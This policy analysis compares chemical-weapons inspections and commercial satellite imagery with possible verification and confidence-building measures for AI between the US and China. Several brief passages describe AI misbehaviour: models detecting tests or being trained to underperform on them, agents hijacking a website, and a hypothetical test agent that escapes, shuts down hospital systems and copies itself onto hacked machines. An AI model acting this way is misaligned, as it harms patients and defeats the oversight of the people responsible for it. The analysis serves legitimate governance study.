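Any member state can ask the OPCW for the name, owner and address of the thiodiglycol site, its main activities and which chemical it handles, but not for the plant's capacity, output or customers. A foreign ministry therefore learns that the plant exists and that international inspectors can check its figures, without seeing those figures itself.

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex protects the rest. Inspectors may ask only for information they need to check compliance, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can run the equipment in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which keeps the company's recipe secret. Governments also protect their companies. A handbook from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Chemical Industry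 Inspections*, instructs the officials who escort inspectors to protect the plant's confidential information.

States can use the same rules to protect themselves. Eight states have declared chemical weapons, and the OPCW still calls one of them "a State Party" in its public report because that state asked it to keep the name secret.

OPCW inspectors, like METR in its assessment of Anthropic, see the evidence, while others mostly get the conclusions. But METR needed the company's permission, while the OPCW answers to its member states, including China and Russia. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Beijing is therefore used to letting foreign inspectors into commercial plants when a treaty subjects its rivals to the same inspections.

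### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Chemical companies had a lot to lose from inspectors, but the main industry associations in the United States, Europe and Japan supported the Convention. They did not want the public to associate them with chemical weapons, particularly after Iraq had used imported ingredients to make mustard gas in the 1980s. They also expected some regulation in any case and wanted to help write the rules.

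In the late 1980s and early 1990s, governments ran dozens of trial inspections, many of them at working commercial plants. These trials let companies learn what a visitor might find out and negotiators learn which records and samples inspectors needed. The industry's advice helped shape the confidentiality rules, and limits such as the 96-hour cap on visits make the inspections easier to tolerate.

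Companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 2000, member states have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other. The main American chemical trade association estimated in 1997 that its member companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied the Senate to ratify.

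Restricting sales to members of an AI agreement would be a weak incentive between the United States and China, because Anthropic already refuses to sell its AI in China. The restriction might work better for chips. If only members could buy the most advanced ones, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to want both countries in the agreement.

AI developers may also have more to fear from inspectors than most chemical companies do. American drug companies opposed routine inspections under a proposed addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the US government rejected the proposal in 2001. An inspector could steal a valuable microbe by taking a small sample, but would learn much less from looking at a chemical plant's pipes. Model weights are more like the microbe, because a thief who copies them has the whole product.

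### Late forms, mismatched shipments and hidden weapons

States are often late with their declarations. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 states with something to declare had reported on 2025, as had six with nothing to declare. The year before, 21 states with something to declare missed the deadline (OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026)). Belgium was one day late, while Kuwait was almost a year late. Neither delay is much evidence of a weapons programme, though a long delay leaves other states without the information they were promised.

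Shipments between members should be easier to check, because the exporting and importing countries both declare them. For 2023, states declared 807 shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them (70%). Many of these discrepancies are presumably innocent, as when a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, but one caused by a false declaration would be hard to spot among so many.

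Syria was a far more serious failure. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared a weapons programme. OPCW experts found so many gaps that Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six more warfare agents. In March 2026, more than a year after the fall of the Assad government, 19 of the 26 issues the experts had raised were still open, and more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme. The director-general reported that information from recent visits further supported the conclusion that the old government had withheld the programme's extent.

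The new government has cooperated, and in July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The false declaration had given the experts specific statements to contradict, but they could not establish the full truth while the government that made it was in power.

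The gaps in Syria's declaration concerned a state weapons programme, not the output of ordinary companies. Routine visits to ink and pesticide factories would probably not have uncovered that programme. Similarly, even accurate reports from commercial AI developers would probably not reveal a secret military AI laboratory to a rival government worried about one.

The Convention does have a way to inspect hidden sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. No state requested a challenge inspection in 2024, and none is known to have done so before. The accuser might have to reveal intelligence, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. After so many years without a challenge, the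 first would also look extraordinarily hostile.

The OPCW's staff can't fill this gap. In March 2026, the director-general told member states that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war.

### An AI version of the system

Many parts of the chemical system have a plausible AI counterpart, and some of the institutions already exist.

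| Step | Chemical plant | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| What to list | Chemicals | Large data centres, training runs or dangerous capabilities |
| Threshold | Weight produced in a year | Number of chips, computing operations or a test score |
| National authority | A government office | CAISI in the United States; the internet regulator in China |
| State declaration | Past and planned production | Past and planned training runs |
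| Inspection | Pipes, records and samples | Chips, electricity use, computing logs and tests of the model |
| What other states see | Site, owner and chemical | Site, developer and size of the run |

Governments fear AI capabilities most, but these would be the hardest thing to list in a schedule, as is done for chemicals. Models already score too high on some tests for the results to be useful, and they can often detect when other tests are being run. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests. Computing power is a less precise indicator of danger but is much easier to measure.

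California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days and could carry out about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. If its owner declares training runs that add up to 9 × 10^26 operations for the year, an inspector can ask about the other 3.6 × 10^26, which is enough for three more runs above the threshold. But the owner can answer that the chips were serving customers. The inspector would need reliable logs to check this, because the same chips can train models and serve customers.

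AI disclosure would also need a counterpart to the rule on adding up plants. Z.ai got all of GLM-5.3's gains from further training of an older base model, so a threshold that counted only new models, or counted each stage of training separately, might have missed GLM-5.3. The count would have to include everything that went into the model.

An inspector would not need to see a developer's code or copy the weights. The inspector could verify a good deal by counting chips and comparing electricity use with the logs. Agreed tests could run on the developer's own machines and report only the scores, much like the blinded chemical analysis. Four days would be enough for some of these checks, but not for everything a rival wants to know. METR still had a wide range of estimates for Anthropic's speed-up after eleven weeks at the company.

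The forecast may be the most useful part to copy. A declaration for 2026 that arrived at the end of March 2027 would describe several OpenAI models that newer ones had already replaced. With notice five days before an unplanned run, or longer before a planned one, a rival would learn about a model before anyone could use it.

### Differences between chemicals and software

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has renounced chemical weapons, so inspectors know what should be absent from a plant, and a nerve agent in an ink factory is evidence of a violation. Governments have not renounced military AI, and a model that can break into computers may be something its government wants and can lawfully have. An inspector could therefore confirm that an AI company's declaration was accurate without giving a rival state any reason to feel safer.

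Governments could agree on narrower prohibitions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a commercial developer's records would be nearly useless for checking that promise, because the armed forces keep the relevant systems. Company inspections would work better for a ban on knowingly helping others to make biological weapons, because developers control the safeguards on their models.

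Chemicals also keep their properties. A tonne of thiodiglycol can make as much mustard gas today as it could in 1997, whereas better methods let AI developers get the same performance from less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and fall well below the threshold. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more companies and more harmless models.

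An even bigger difference is that models can be copied. A developer can publish a model's weights and still have them, and nobody has to declare the downloads, whereas a factory that exports a tonne of a chemical has a tonne less, and two governments should have a record of the shipment. Inspections could still cover the original training, but after that inspectors would have no fixed set of sites to visit. A developer can also change a model the day after a test. A digital fingerprint of the weights would prove which version the inspectors had examined, but not that the developer was still using it.

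### Published proposals and objections

Researchers have borrowed from the Convention when designing rules for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists the Convention among the arms control treaties studied for lessons on military AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI governance from earlier security agreements.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one of the most detailed designs for inspecting AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they held, and the developer would keep records of the training run that produced them. An inspector could later examine a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large data centre. These measures could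 help an inspector determine what happened to the missing 3.6 × 10^26 operations.

The design depends on both sides trusting the chips, which is a serious problem because Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing backdoors. Examining the hardware jointly might help, but it would expose some of the manufacturer's secrets. The scheme also wouldn't cover chips that companies bought before it began, and these would remain a concern until they wore out or became too slow to matter.

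Another proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, uses trade much as the Convention does. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI met its standards, and members would refuse certain AI-related trade with uncertified countries. The proposal covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept but leaves out the military programmes that a rival has most reason to fear.

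The 2025 review also reports critics' objection that AI is developing faster than international institutions can respond, and the suggestion that several overlapping institutions may emerge instead of a single one. The Convention's record partly supports the objection. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, additions to the schedules covering such agents did not take effect until June 2020. They were the first changes ever made to the schedules. Using a Novichok to kill someone was already illegal, however, because the Convention's ban depends on purpose. An AI agreement could copy this by banning certain uses outright and letting technical staff adjust the thresholds, if governments could first agree on which uses to ban.

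## Satellite imagery companies as providers of transparency between states

A satellite can photograph a chemical plant, a missile base or a data centre without permission from the country below. The country can't leave out embarrassing details, as it could in a declaration or when escorting an inspector. For decades only a few governments had good satellite images, and they kept them secret. Private companies now sell them, so a foreign ministry, a newspaper or a university can buy evidence about a state without relying on the state's own account.

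### What the companies sell

Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and the revisit rate is how often satellites return to the same place. At a resolution of 3 metres, a new building is easy to see but a car is only a pixel or two. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can count the cars. Sharper images usually cover smaller areas, so a buyer often has to choose between coverage and detail.

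Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 satellites that can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, specialises in sharper pictures. In one demonstration, a 30-centimetre-resolution Vantor image was ready to view after 13 minutes (Werner, *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes*, 2026).

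Governments are these companies' most important customers. Maxar (2025) reported more than 70 international customers, whose uses range from national security to mapping. Planet also sells to insurers, commodity traders, researchers and news organisations, but defence and intelligence is the fastest-growing part of its business. A newsroom can buy a single sharp image from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars.

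To interpret a satellite image, an analyst compares it with older images of the same place, looks for features that match a known type of site, and checks the result against other sources. Open Nuclear Network notes that governments train their imagery analysts for several months and use a two-person system, in which nobody can circulate a finding before a standard quality check. Private analysts are not required to do either, but they can publish the images with their claims so that other people can look for mistakes.

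### The missile silos near Yumen

On 30 June 2021 the Washington Post reported that China was building more than 100 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in its western desert. Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the Middlebury Institute in California, had found them in Planet's satellite images. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) explain in *Chinese ICBM Silos* how they drew this conclusion from the images.

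1. They searched widely. The site, near Yumen in Gansu province, covers about 700 square miles. A sharp image covers about 30, so a buyer would need at least 23 of them to see the whole site once, and would first have to know where to look. Planet's near-daily images at 3 metres covered all of it.
2. They recognised a feature. Distinctive shelters stood over the construction sites, and the analysts had seen the same shelters at a Chinese missile training area, where parts of a silo lay in the open. Some images of Yumen also showed a round pit before a shelter went over it.
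3. They checked the layout. The shelters were about 3 kilometres apart, and trenches, presumably for cables, connected groups of ten to what might be launch control centres.
4. They went back through older images to date the work. They had first said that construction began after February 2021, but on a closer look they found that it had started in March 2020, and they published the correction.

Analysts first counted 120 silos. According to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, the Federation of American Scientists then announced another 110 near Hami on 26 July, and a US Air Force institute disclosed a possible third field on 12 August. Later images showed progress at all three fields, but China had still neither confirmed nor denied that the silos were for missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile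 Silo Construction* (2021).

So far the case shows how well this kind of transparency can work. China had declared nothing, and within weeks anyone could read about one of its most sensitive military projects and examine the evidence. The shelters were visible in the images regardless of who examined them, even though the Chinese newspaper Global Times condemned the finding and a Chinese official might add that Lewis later advised the US Secretary of State.

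The images were much less informative about how many missiles China would have. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had around 100 ICBMs, so 120 full silos would have more than doubled the force. But China had built decoy silos before, and the United States had once planned its own "shell game", hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, or 23 shelters for each missile. At that ratio, the Yumen field would hold about five missiles. Lewis and Eveleth worked from the same images, but Lewis leaned strongly towards the shell-game explanation and Eveleth was neutral.

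China's intentions were even harder to judge. Lewis and Eveleth thought China was expanding its force partly so that enough missiles would survive an American first strike, which is a defensive reason. An American official could accept that explanation and still dislike having more missiles pointed at the United States. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, seemed pleased with the discovery. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reports that he suggested people who enjoyed such images "keep looking". Private discoveries presumably let him discuss Chinese silos without revealing what American spy satellites could see.

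### How the home state keeps its hold

Satellite imagery companies must obey their own governments, even when they photograph other countries. Every American operator has needed a licence since 1992, and the licence lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as "shutter control". Columbia Journalism Review explains that such an order is largely protected from challenges based on press freedom because it goes to a satellite company and not to a publisher. The government has never formally used this power, probably because it has had easier ways to get the same result.

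| Lever | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shutter control | The government orders a company to withhold images | Never formally used |
| Resolution limit | Companies may not sell images above a certain sharpness | Israel: a 2-metre limit, later relaxed to 0.4 metres |
| Exclusive purchase | The government buys all the images of an area | Afghanistan, 2001 |
| Control as a customer | The government stops sharing images it has bought | Ukraine, 2025 |
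| Request | The government asks companies to withhold images voluntarily | The Middle East, 2026 |

KeepTrack (2026) reports that the United States relaxed its limit on the sharpness of images of Israel after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper ones. Buying exclusive rights to images is also less effective when competitors can sell similar ones. It worked over Afghanistan because only one commercial satellite could take sharp pictures of the country. In 2020 the United States revised its rules to account for foreign competition, and promised that any restrictions would cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

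Large government contracts make it hard for imagery companies to refuse government requests to withhold images. CSET's *Eyes Wide Open* recommends that the US government buy more from these companies while continuing to let them sell world-leading images commercially. Buying more could undermine those commercial sales, since a company that earns more from the government has more to lose by selling an image the government wants withheld.

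### Ukraine in March 2025

Ukraine had been using Maxar's images through a US government programme, Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. In early March 2025, when President Trump suspended intelligence sharing with Kyiv, Ukrainian users found their accounts blocked. Maxar said the US government had decided to "temporarily suspend" the accounts, Arab News reported. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles such images for the US government, confirmed this and cited the administration's directive on support to Ukraine (Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025)).

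On 8 March Maxar tried to reassure its other customers by saying that it had changed nothing for direct customers, that Ukraine was not one of them, and that any disruption was another customer's decision. This was consistent with what the agency had said, but it would not have comforted a government that received its images free from the United States. Access returned on 12 March, a day after talks between the United States and Ukraine ended the suspension of military aid, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

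The images remained just as accurate during the suspension. Ukraine lost access to them because of a dispute with the provider's government that was unrelated to satellites.

### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026. In the first days, news organisations used commercial satellite images to show damage to American bases and to establish that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this finding about the school.

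On 6 March Planet imposed a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states and Iraq. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians. On 4 April it told customers that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold", and it began releasing images taken since about 9 March only case by case. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request. The Pentagon declined to say whether it had asked, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Outsiders therefore could not be sure how much of the restriction was government policy.

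Protecting soldiers was a reasonable aim, since a recent image can show where aircraft are parked. But Sam Lair, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and guessed that the indefinite delay had more to do with embarrassing discoveries. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used American commercial images. Iran had its own satellite, and several news outlets reported that it was getting images from China.

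Planet later restored about 250,000 of the images, which documented damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). It restored them in early July, a few days before American attacks resumed. The restoration fits a security motive better than a wish to hide the evidence permanently. Still, the images came back months after the period when they would have been most useful. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, puts that period at the first one to three days after a strike, when the two sides' accounts still conflict.

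*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that by November the restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces were officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee has also asked for a plan to regulate imagery companies that hold government contracts.

Satellite companies have no stake in making most of the places they photograph look good, so they avoid the main weakness of AI companies' safety reports. But they are least independent when their own government is involved, and their choice of which images to release can mislead even if every image is genuine. In early March, for example, the images Vantor was releasing to the press mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, so a reader who saw only those would have learned little about damage to the other side.

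### Buying from several countries

A buyer who distrusts one provider's government can go to another provider. Journalists replaced Planet's images with pictures from European, Asian and South American satellites, including those of the European Union's Copernicus programme, whose images are free. Copernicus images have a much lower resolution than Planet's, but they still revealed a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal.

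An interested party's images can be useful if someone else's images are available for comparison. Iranian media published 128 pictures of damage to American bases, and the Washington Post checked 109 of them against Copernicus images, according to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. The Post also used Planet's last available images from before the cut-off. The Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine, and the Post counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 sites. In older Planet images, it found ten more damaged structures that the Iranian pictures did not show.

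Chinese companies have the strongest motive to photograph what American ones withhold. The Chinese firm MizarVision published images of American military activity during the war, and in May the United States sanctioned it and two other Chinese companies for supplying images to Iran. NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide pictures of the areas that American companies were withholding. For the same reason, American companies are a good source on Chinese missile silos. Companies from rival states can each publish what the other side's companies withhold, provided that neither state can pressure companies on both sides.

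European suppliers are less independent of Washington than they look. On 26 May American officials asked the EU to delay some of its Copernicus images by 24 hours, and on 13 July the EU agreed to do so for an area in the Sea of Oman. Geoawesome (2026) reports that the aim was to prevent uses of the data that could threaten the EU, its members or their allies. AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that in November the EU announced restrictions on its images of the Middle East, again to protect European interests.

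An extra supplier is more valuable if it decides independently of the others. Suppose an American, a European and a Chinese supplier each have a 50% chance of withholding images of a war. If they decide independently, the chance that all three withhold them is 12.5%. If the European supplier always does what the American one does, the chance doubles to 25%.

Some governments want their own satellites. *ICEYE sees role as Europe's defense space-intelligence linchpin* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports that the Finnish company ICEYE hopes to build a fleet large enough for European forces to plan ground operations without American data. The United Arab Emirates already controls five radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night at a resolution of 25 centimetres. But it made them in partnership with ICEYE, so it still depends partly on Finnish export policy. Kelevitch concludes that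 the Gulf states have swapped one foreign dependence for several others. That is still an improvement, because Washington can't switch off the Emirati satellites, and export restrictions on new satellites don't disable those already in orbit.

### Measuring an AI data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large AI data centres with satellite images, permits and company announcements, and publishes estimates of their power and computing capacity. Cooling equipment is a guide to a data centre's power use because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The equipment is bulky and usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a sharp image shows how many cooling units there are and how many fans each one has. Planet's 3-metre images would reveal a new building, but an analyst would need a resolution closer to 30 centimetres to count the fans.

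Here is how such an estimate might go, with invented numbers.

1. An image shows 160 cooling units. Units of that type and size typically remove about 1.5 megawatts of heat each, which makes 240 megawatts.
2. Operators keep spare units in case some fail. If a sixth are spare, the chips and their servers use about 200 megawatts.
3. The image doesn't show how fast the fans turn, so the true figure could be half or twice as large. The range is 100 to 400 megawatts.
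4. A permit limits the whole site to 300 megawatts. If the site needs 1.2 megawatts for every megawatt that reaches the servers, the servers can use at most 250. The range narrows to 100 to 250 megawatts.
5. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, the site has room for 50,000 to 125,000 chips, with a best guess of 100,000.

At the chip speed in the earlier inspection example, the site would need about 29 days for a training run that reaches California's threshold, with a range of 23 to 58 days. That is precise enough to catch some false statements. If a company declared that it had finished such a run in ten days at this site alone, a foreign analyst would have good reason to doubt it. However, much of that precision comes from the permit, and if a government kept its permits secret, foreign analysts would have only the wider range.

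Large data centres also take long enough to build that satellite images can give other states some warning. A state that sees no new ones in a rival country for a year can be fairly confident that the rival's computing power is not about to jump, unless the sites are hidden or the developer is renting chips abroad. For a government that fears a decisive lead, this could be more reassuring than any safety framework the developer publishes, because the developer does not control what the satellite records.

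Satellite images of a finished data centre, like those of a finished missile silo, don't show what is inside. The building may not have its chips yet, or may hold older ones than the analyst assumed. A full and busy site also needs the same cooling whether it is training a model, serving customers or doing work for an intelligence agency. Several companies may rent space in one building, so the owner's name on a permit doesn't establish whose models run there.

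Satellite images also show nothing about safety. A building looks the same from above whether the developer inside tests its models for weeks or not at all, and whether or not its safeguards work. To learn about these, a foreign government has to rely on the company's own documents or on someone the company has given access.

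## Whether company disclosure can replace measures between governments

A foreign government can locate a data centre by satellite and learn something about its models from company documents. But if one of those models starts damaging hospitals abroad, that government needs someone to call. The company can answer some of its questions, but only the company's home government can answer others.

### Six functions compared

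Confidence-building measures build trust only if states develop and apply them jointly, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. A company's system card doesn't meet this condition because no foreign government helps decide what goes into it, but it may still provide some of the same reassurance.

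| Function | Can companies do it? | What companies can provide | What only governments can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Partly | Facts about commercial models, tests and accidents | Facts about military and intelligence use |
| Giving notice | Sometimes; otherwise they supply input | Warning of a coming release | Warning of the state's own tests and deployments |
| Explaining an incident quickly | They supply input | Logs, a likely cause, and whether the agent is still running | A statement on whether a state agency was involved |
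| Consulting | No | Experts who can advise the negotiators | Officials with the authority to answer |
| Verifying | They supply input | Access to models, staff and records | A right to inspect even when a company objects |
| Binding future conduct | Only their own | Promises about their products | Promises about the state |

Companies come closest to replacing governments in sharing information, because they hold the test results. They can also give notice, as Z.ai did with its two-week warning about GLM-5.3. But governments sometimes know about a model before the public does. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that a June 2026 executive order encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Washington could use that time to warn Beijing, but it would probably say little about the test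 results, since even the benchmark used to decide which models qualify is secret.

Companies are least able to help with consultation between governments. When a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, Anthropic had no authority to discuss what China might offer in return.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. The talks took about 18 weeks to start.

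On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The dialogue's origin in trade talks helps explain why the US Treasury, which has little experience with AI, is leading for the American side.

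Both governments issued statements after Xi's visit to Washington that week, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November", but its wording was otherwise nearly the same. Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

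Neither the American nor the Chinese government presented this as a large step. On the day of his talks with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether Beijing had adopted the narrower American approach, China's foreign ministry spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, but that China was willing to talk to the United States through the new dialogue (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

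In more detailed remarks on 10 November, reproduced in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He again said they had agreed to establish the incident channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

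Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because being "involved" could mean approving every strike or only switching a system on.

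| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role for companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Met in September; unclear whether Shenzhen counted as the November round | None in the September statements |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; staff and procedures still unknown in mid-November | None in the September statements |
| Exchange of testing practice | Expected by Bessent | Not stated, though American government testers rely on companies' voluntary cooperation |
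| Military crisis communications | Agreement to sign a memorandum | None |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Agreed, by Bessent's account | None |

The dialogue has begun, but the channel, which would matter most in a crisis, may only have been promised. Lim and Kok also doubt that a working channel would be enough, given the record of earlier ones. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

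### An American agent in Chinese hospitals

Suppose that in February 2027, when the New York and Illinois reporting laws will be in force, an American developer is testing an AI agent. The agent gets onto the internet and shuts down scheduling systems at hospitals in a Chinese city, and several patients are harmed that night. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists similar but less harmful incidents from the summer of 2026, involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. In one, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

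The times below are invented, except for the legal deadlines. The timeline is based on the assumptions that the deadlines run from hour 12, when the developer recognises the incident, and that harm to patients abroad counts under the state laws.

| Time since the first outage | What happens | What Beijing learns | Who can promise what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Chinese engineers trace the traffic to American servers | Where the attack came from, but not who ordered it | Nobody can promise anything |
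| Hour 2 | Beijing calls Washington, if the channel works | Whether US officials admit to knowing anything | Washington can promise to investigate |
| Hour 12 | The developer notices the agent and cuts it off | Nothing yet | The developer can stop copies on its own servers |
| Hour 30 | The developer publishes a short notice | Which model it was, and the developer's explanation | The developer can promise not to restart the test |
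| Hour 84 | The 72-hour reports to New York and Illinois fall due | Nothing, unless an office chooses to share its report | The state offices control neither the agent nor US policy |
| Day 15½ | The 15-day report to California falls due | Nothing, because the report is confidential | California's office is in the same position |

Companies' reports to US states would come too late to help the Chinese government decide, on the first night of an incident, whether the United States was attacking it. The reports are useful for learning from accidents, and a company may report early, but they go to officials in New York, Illinois and California rather than to the Chinese government.

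The call at hour 2 helps even though the American official who answers it knows less than the Chinese engineers. The official can give the leading developers the engineers' description of the traffic and ask whether it matches anything they are running. If one of them finds the agent at hour 4, the attack ends eight hours sooner. A company's web page can't replace the call, because the developers first need information from the Chinese engineers.

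Whether anyone could promise that the agent will stop depends on where it is running. The developer can stop it on the company's own servers, but not if it has copied itself onto hacked machines. If someone had built the agent from an open-weight model, there might be no developer able to stop it. The US government would need the developer's technical help to stop the agent, and the government's legal powers are unclear. Asia Society describes specific federal authority to monitor, evaluate or hold back frontier models as practically non-existent. However, only the US government could say on behalf of the United States that none of its agencies was responsible and that none would exploit the damage.

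Beijing would want the developer's evidence and Washington's statement together. Suppose a Chinese official initially sees a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. The developer then calls it an accident, which it would do with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.6 if it were covering for an intelligence agency. The official's estimate falls to 40%. Washington next passes on the developer's logs, and they match what the Chinese engineers recorded. If such a match had a probability of 0.9 after an accident and 0.2 after a deliberate attack, the estimate falls to 13%. (All these numbers are invented too.)

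Incident logs can be persuasive because the victim holds some of the same records and can compare them. A foreign ministry can't check most of a system card against its own records. The developer could send the logs directly to a Chinese ministry, but its lawyers would probably want Washington's permission before it shared technical records of an attack.

### Which measures states told UNIDIR they wanted

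UNIDIR asked a wider group of governments about AI measures at a closed workshop in late May 2024. Puscas writes that the delegates came from every UN regional group, but doesn't say which countries or how many. The delegates scored ten suggested measures, divided into 16 options, for acceptability (political acceptance and feasibility) and for expected positive effect. Both scales ran from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The table shows ten of the options.

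| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| International expert meetings on misuse and proliferation | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the highest-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
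| Working-level exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international mechanism for AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| New UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates thought agreement on high-risk uses would be the most useful measure, but no company can make such an agreement for a state. Companies could contribute most to publishing good practice in testing, which delegates found easier to accept but less useful. They considered military talks both useful and acceptable. They liked new institutions least, and Puscas suggests that some feared duplicating existing work or lacked the staff to attend more meetings.

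The differences are small, and Puscas presents the results as illustrative, since a larger group might have answered differently. UNIDIR didn't ask delegates to score company documents, so the survey doesn't measure how much they would trust one. The survey also took place two years before Mythos and the summer of break-outs, and those events may have made governments more willing to accept an incident mechanism.

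### Temporary scaffolding, useful input or distraction

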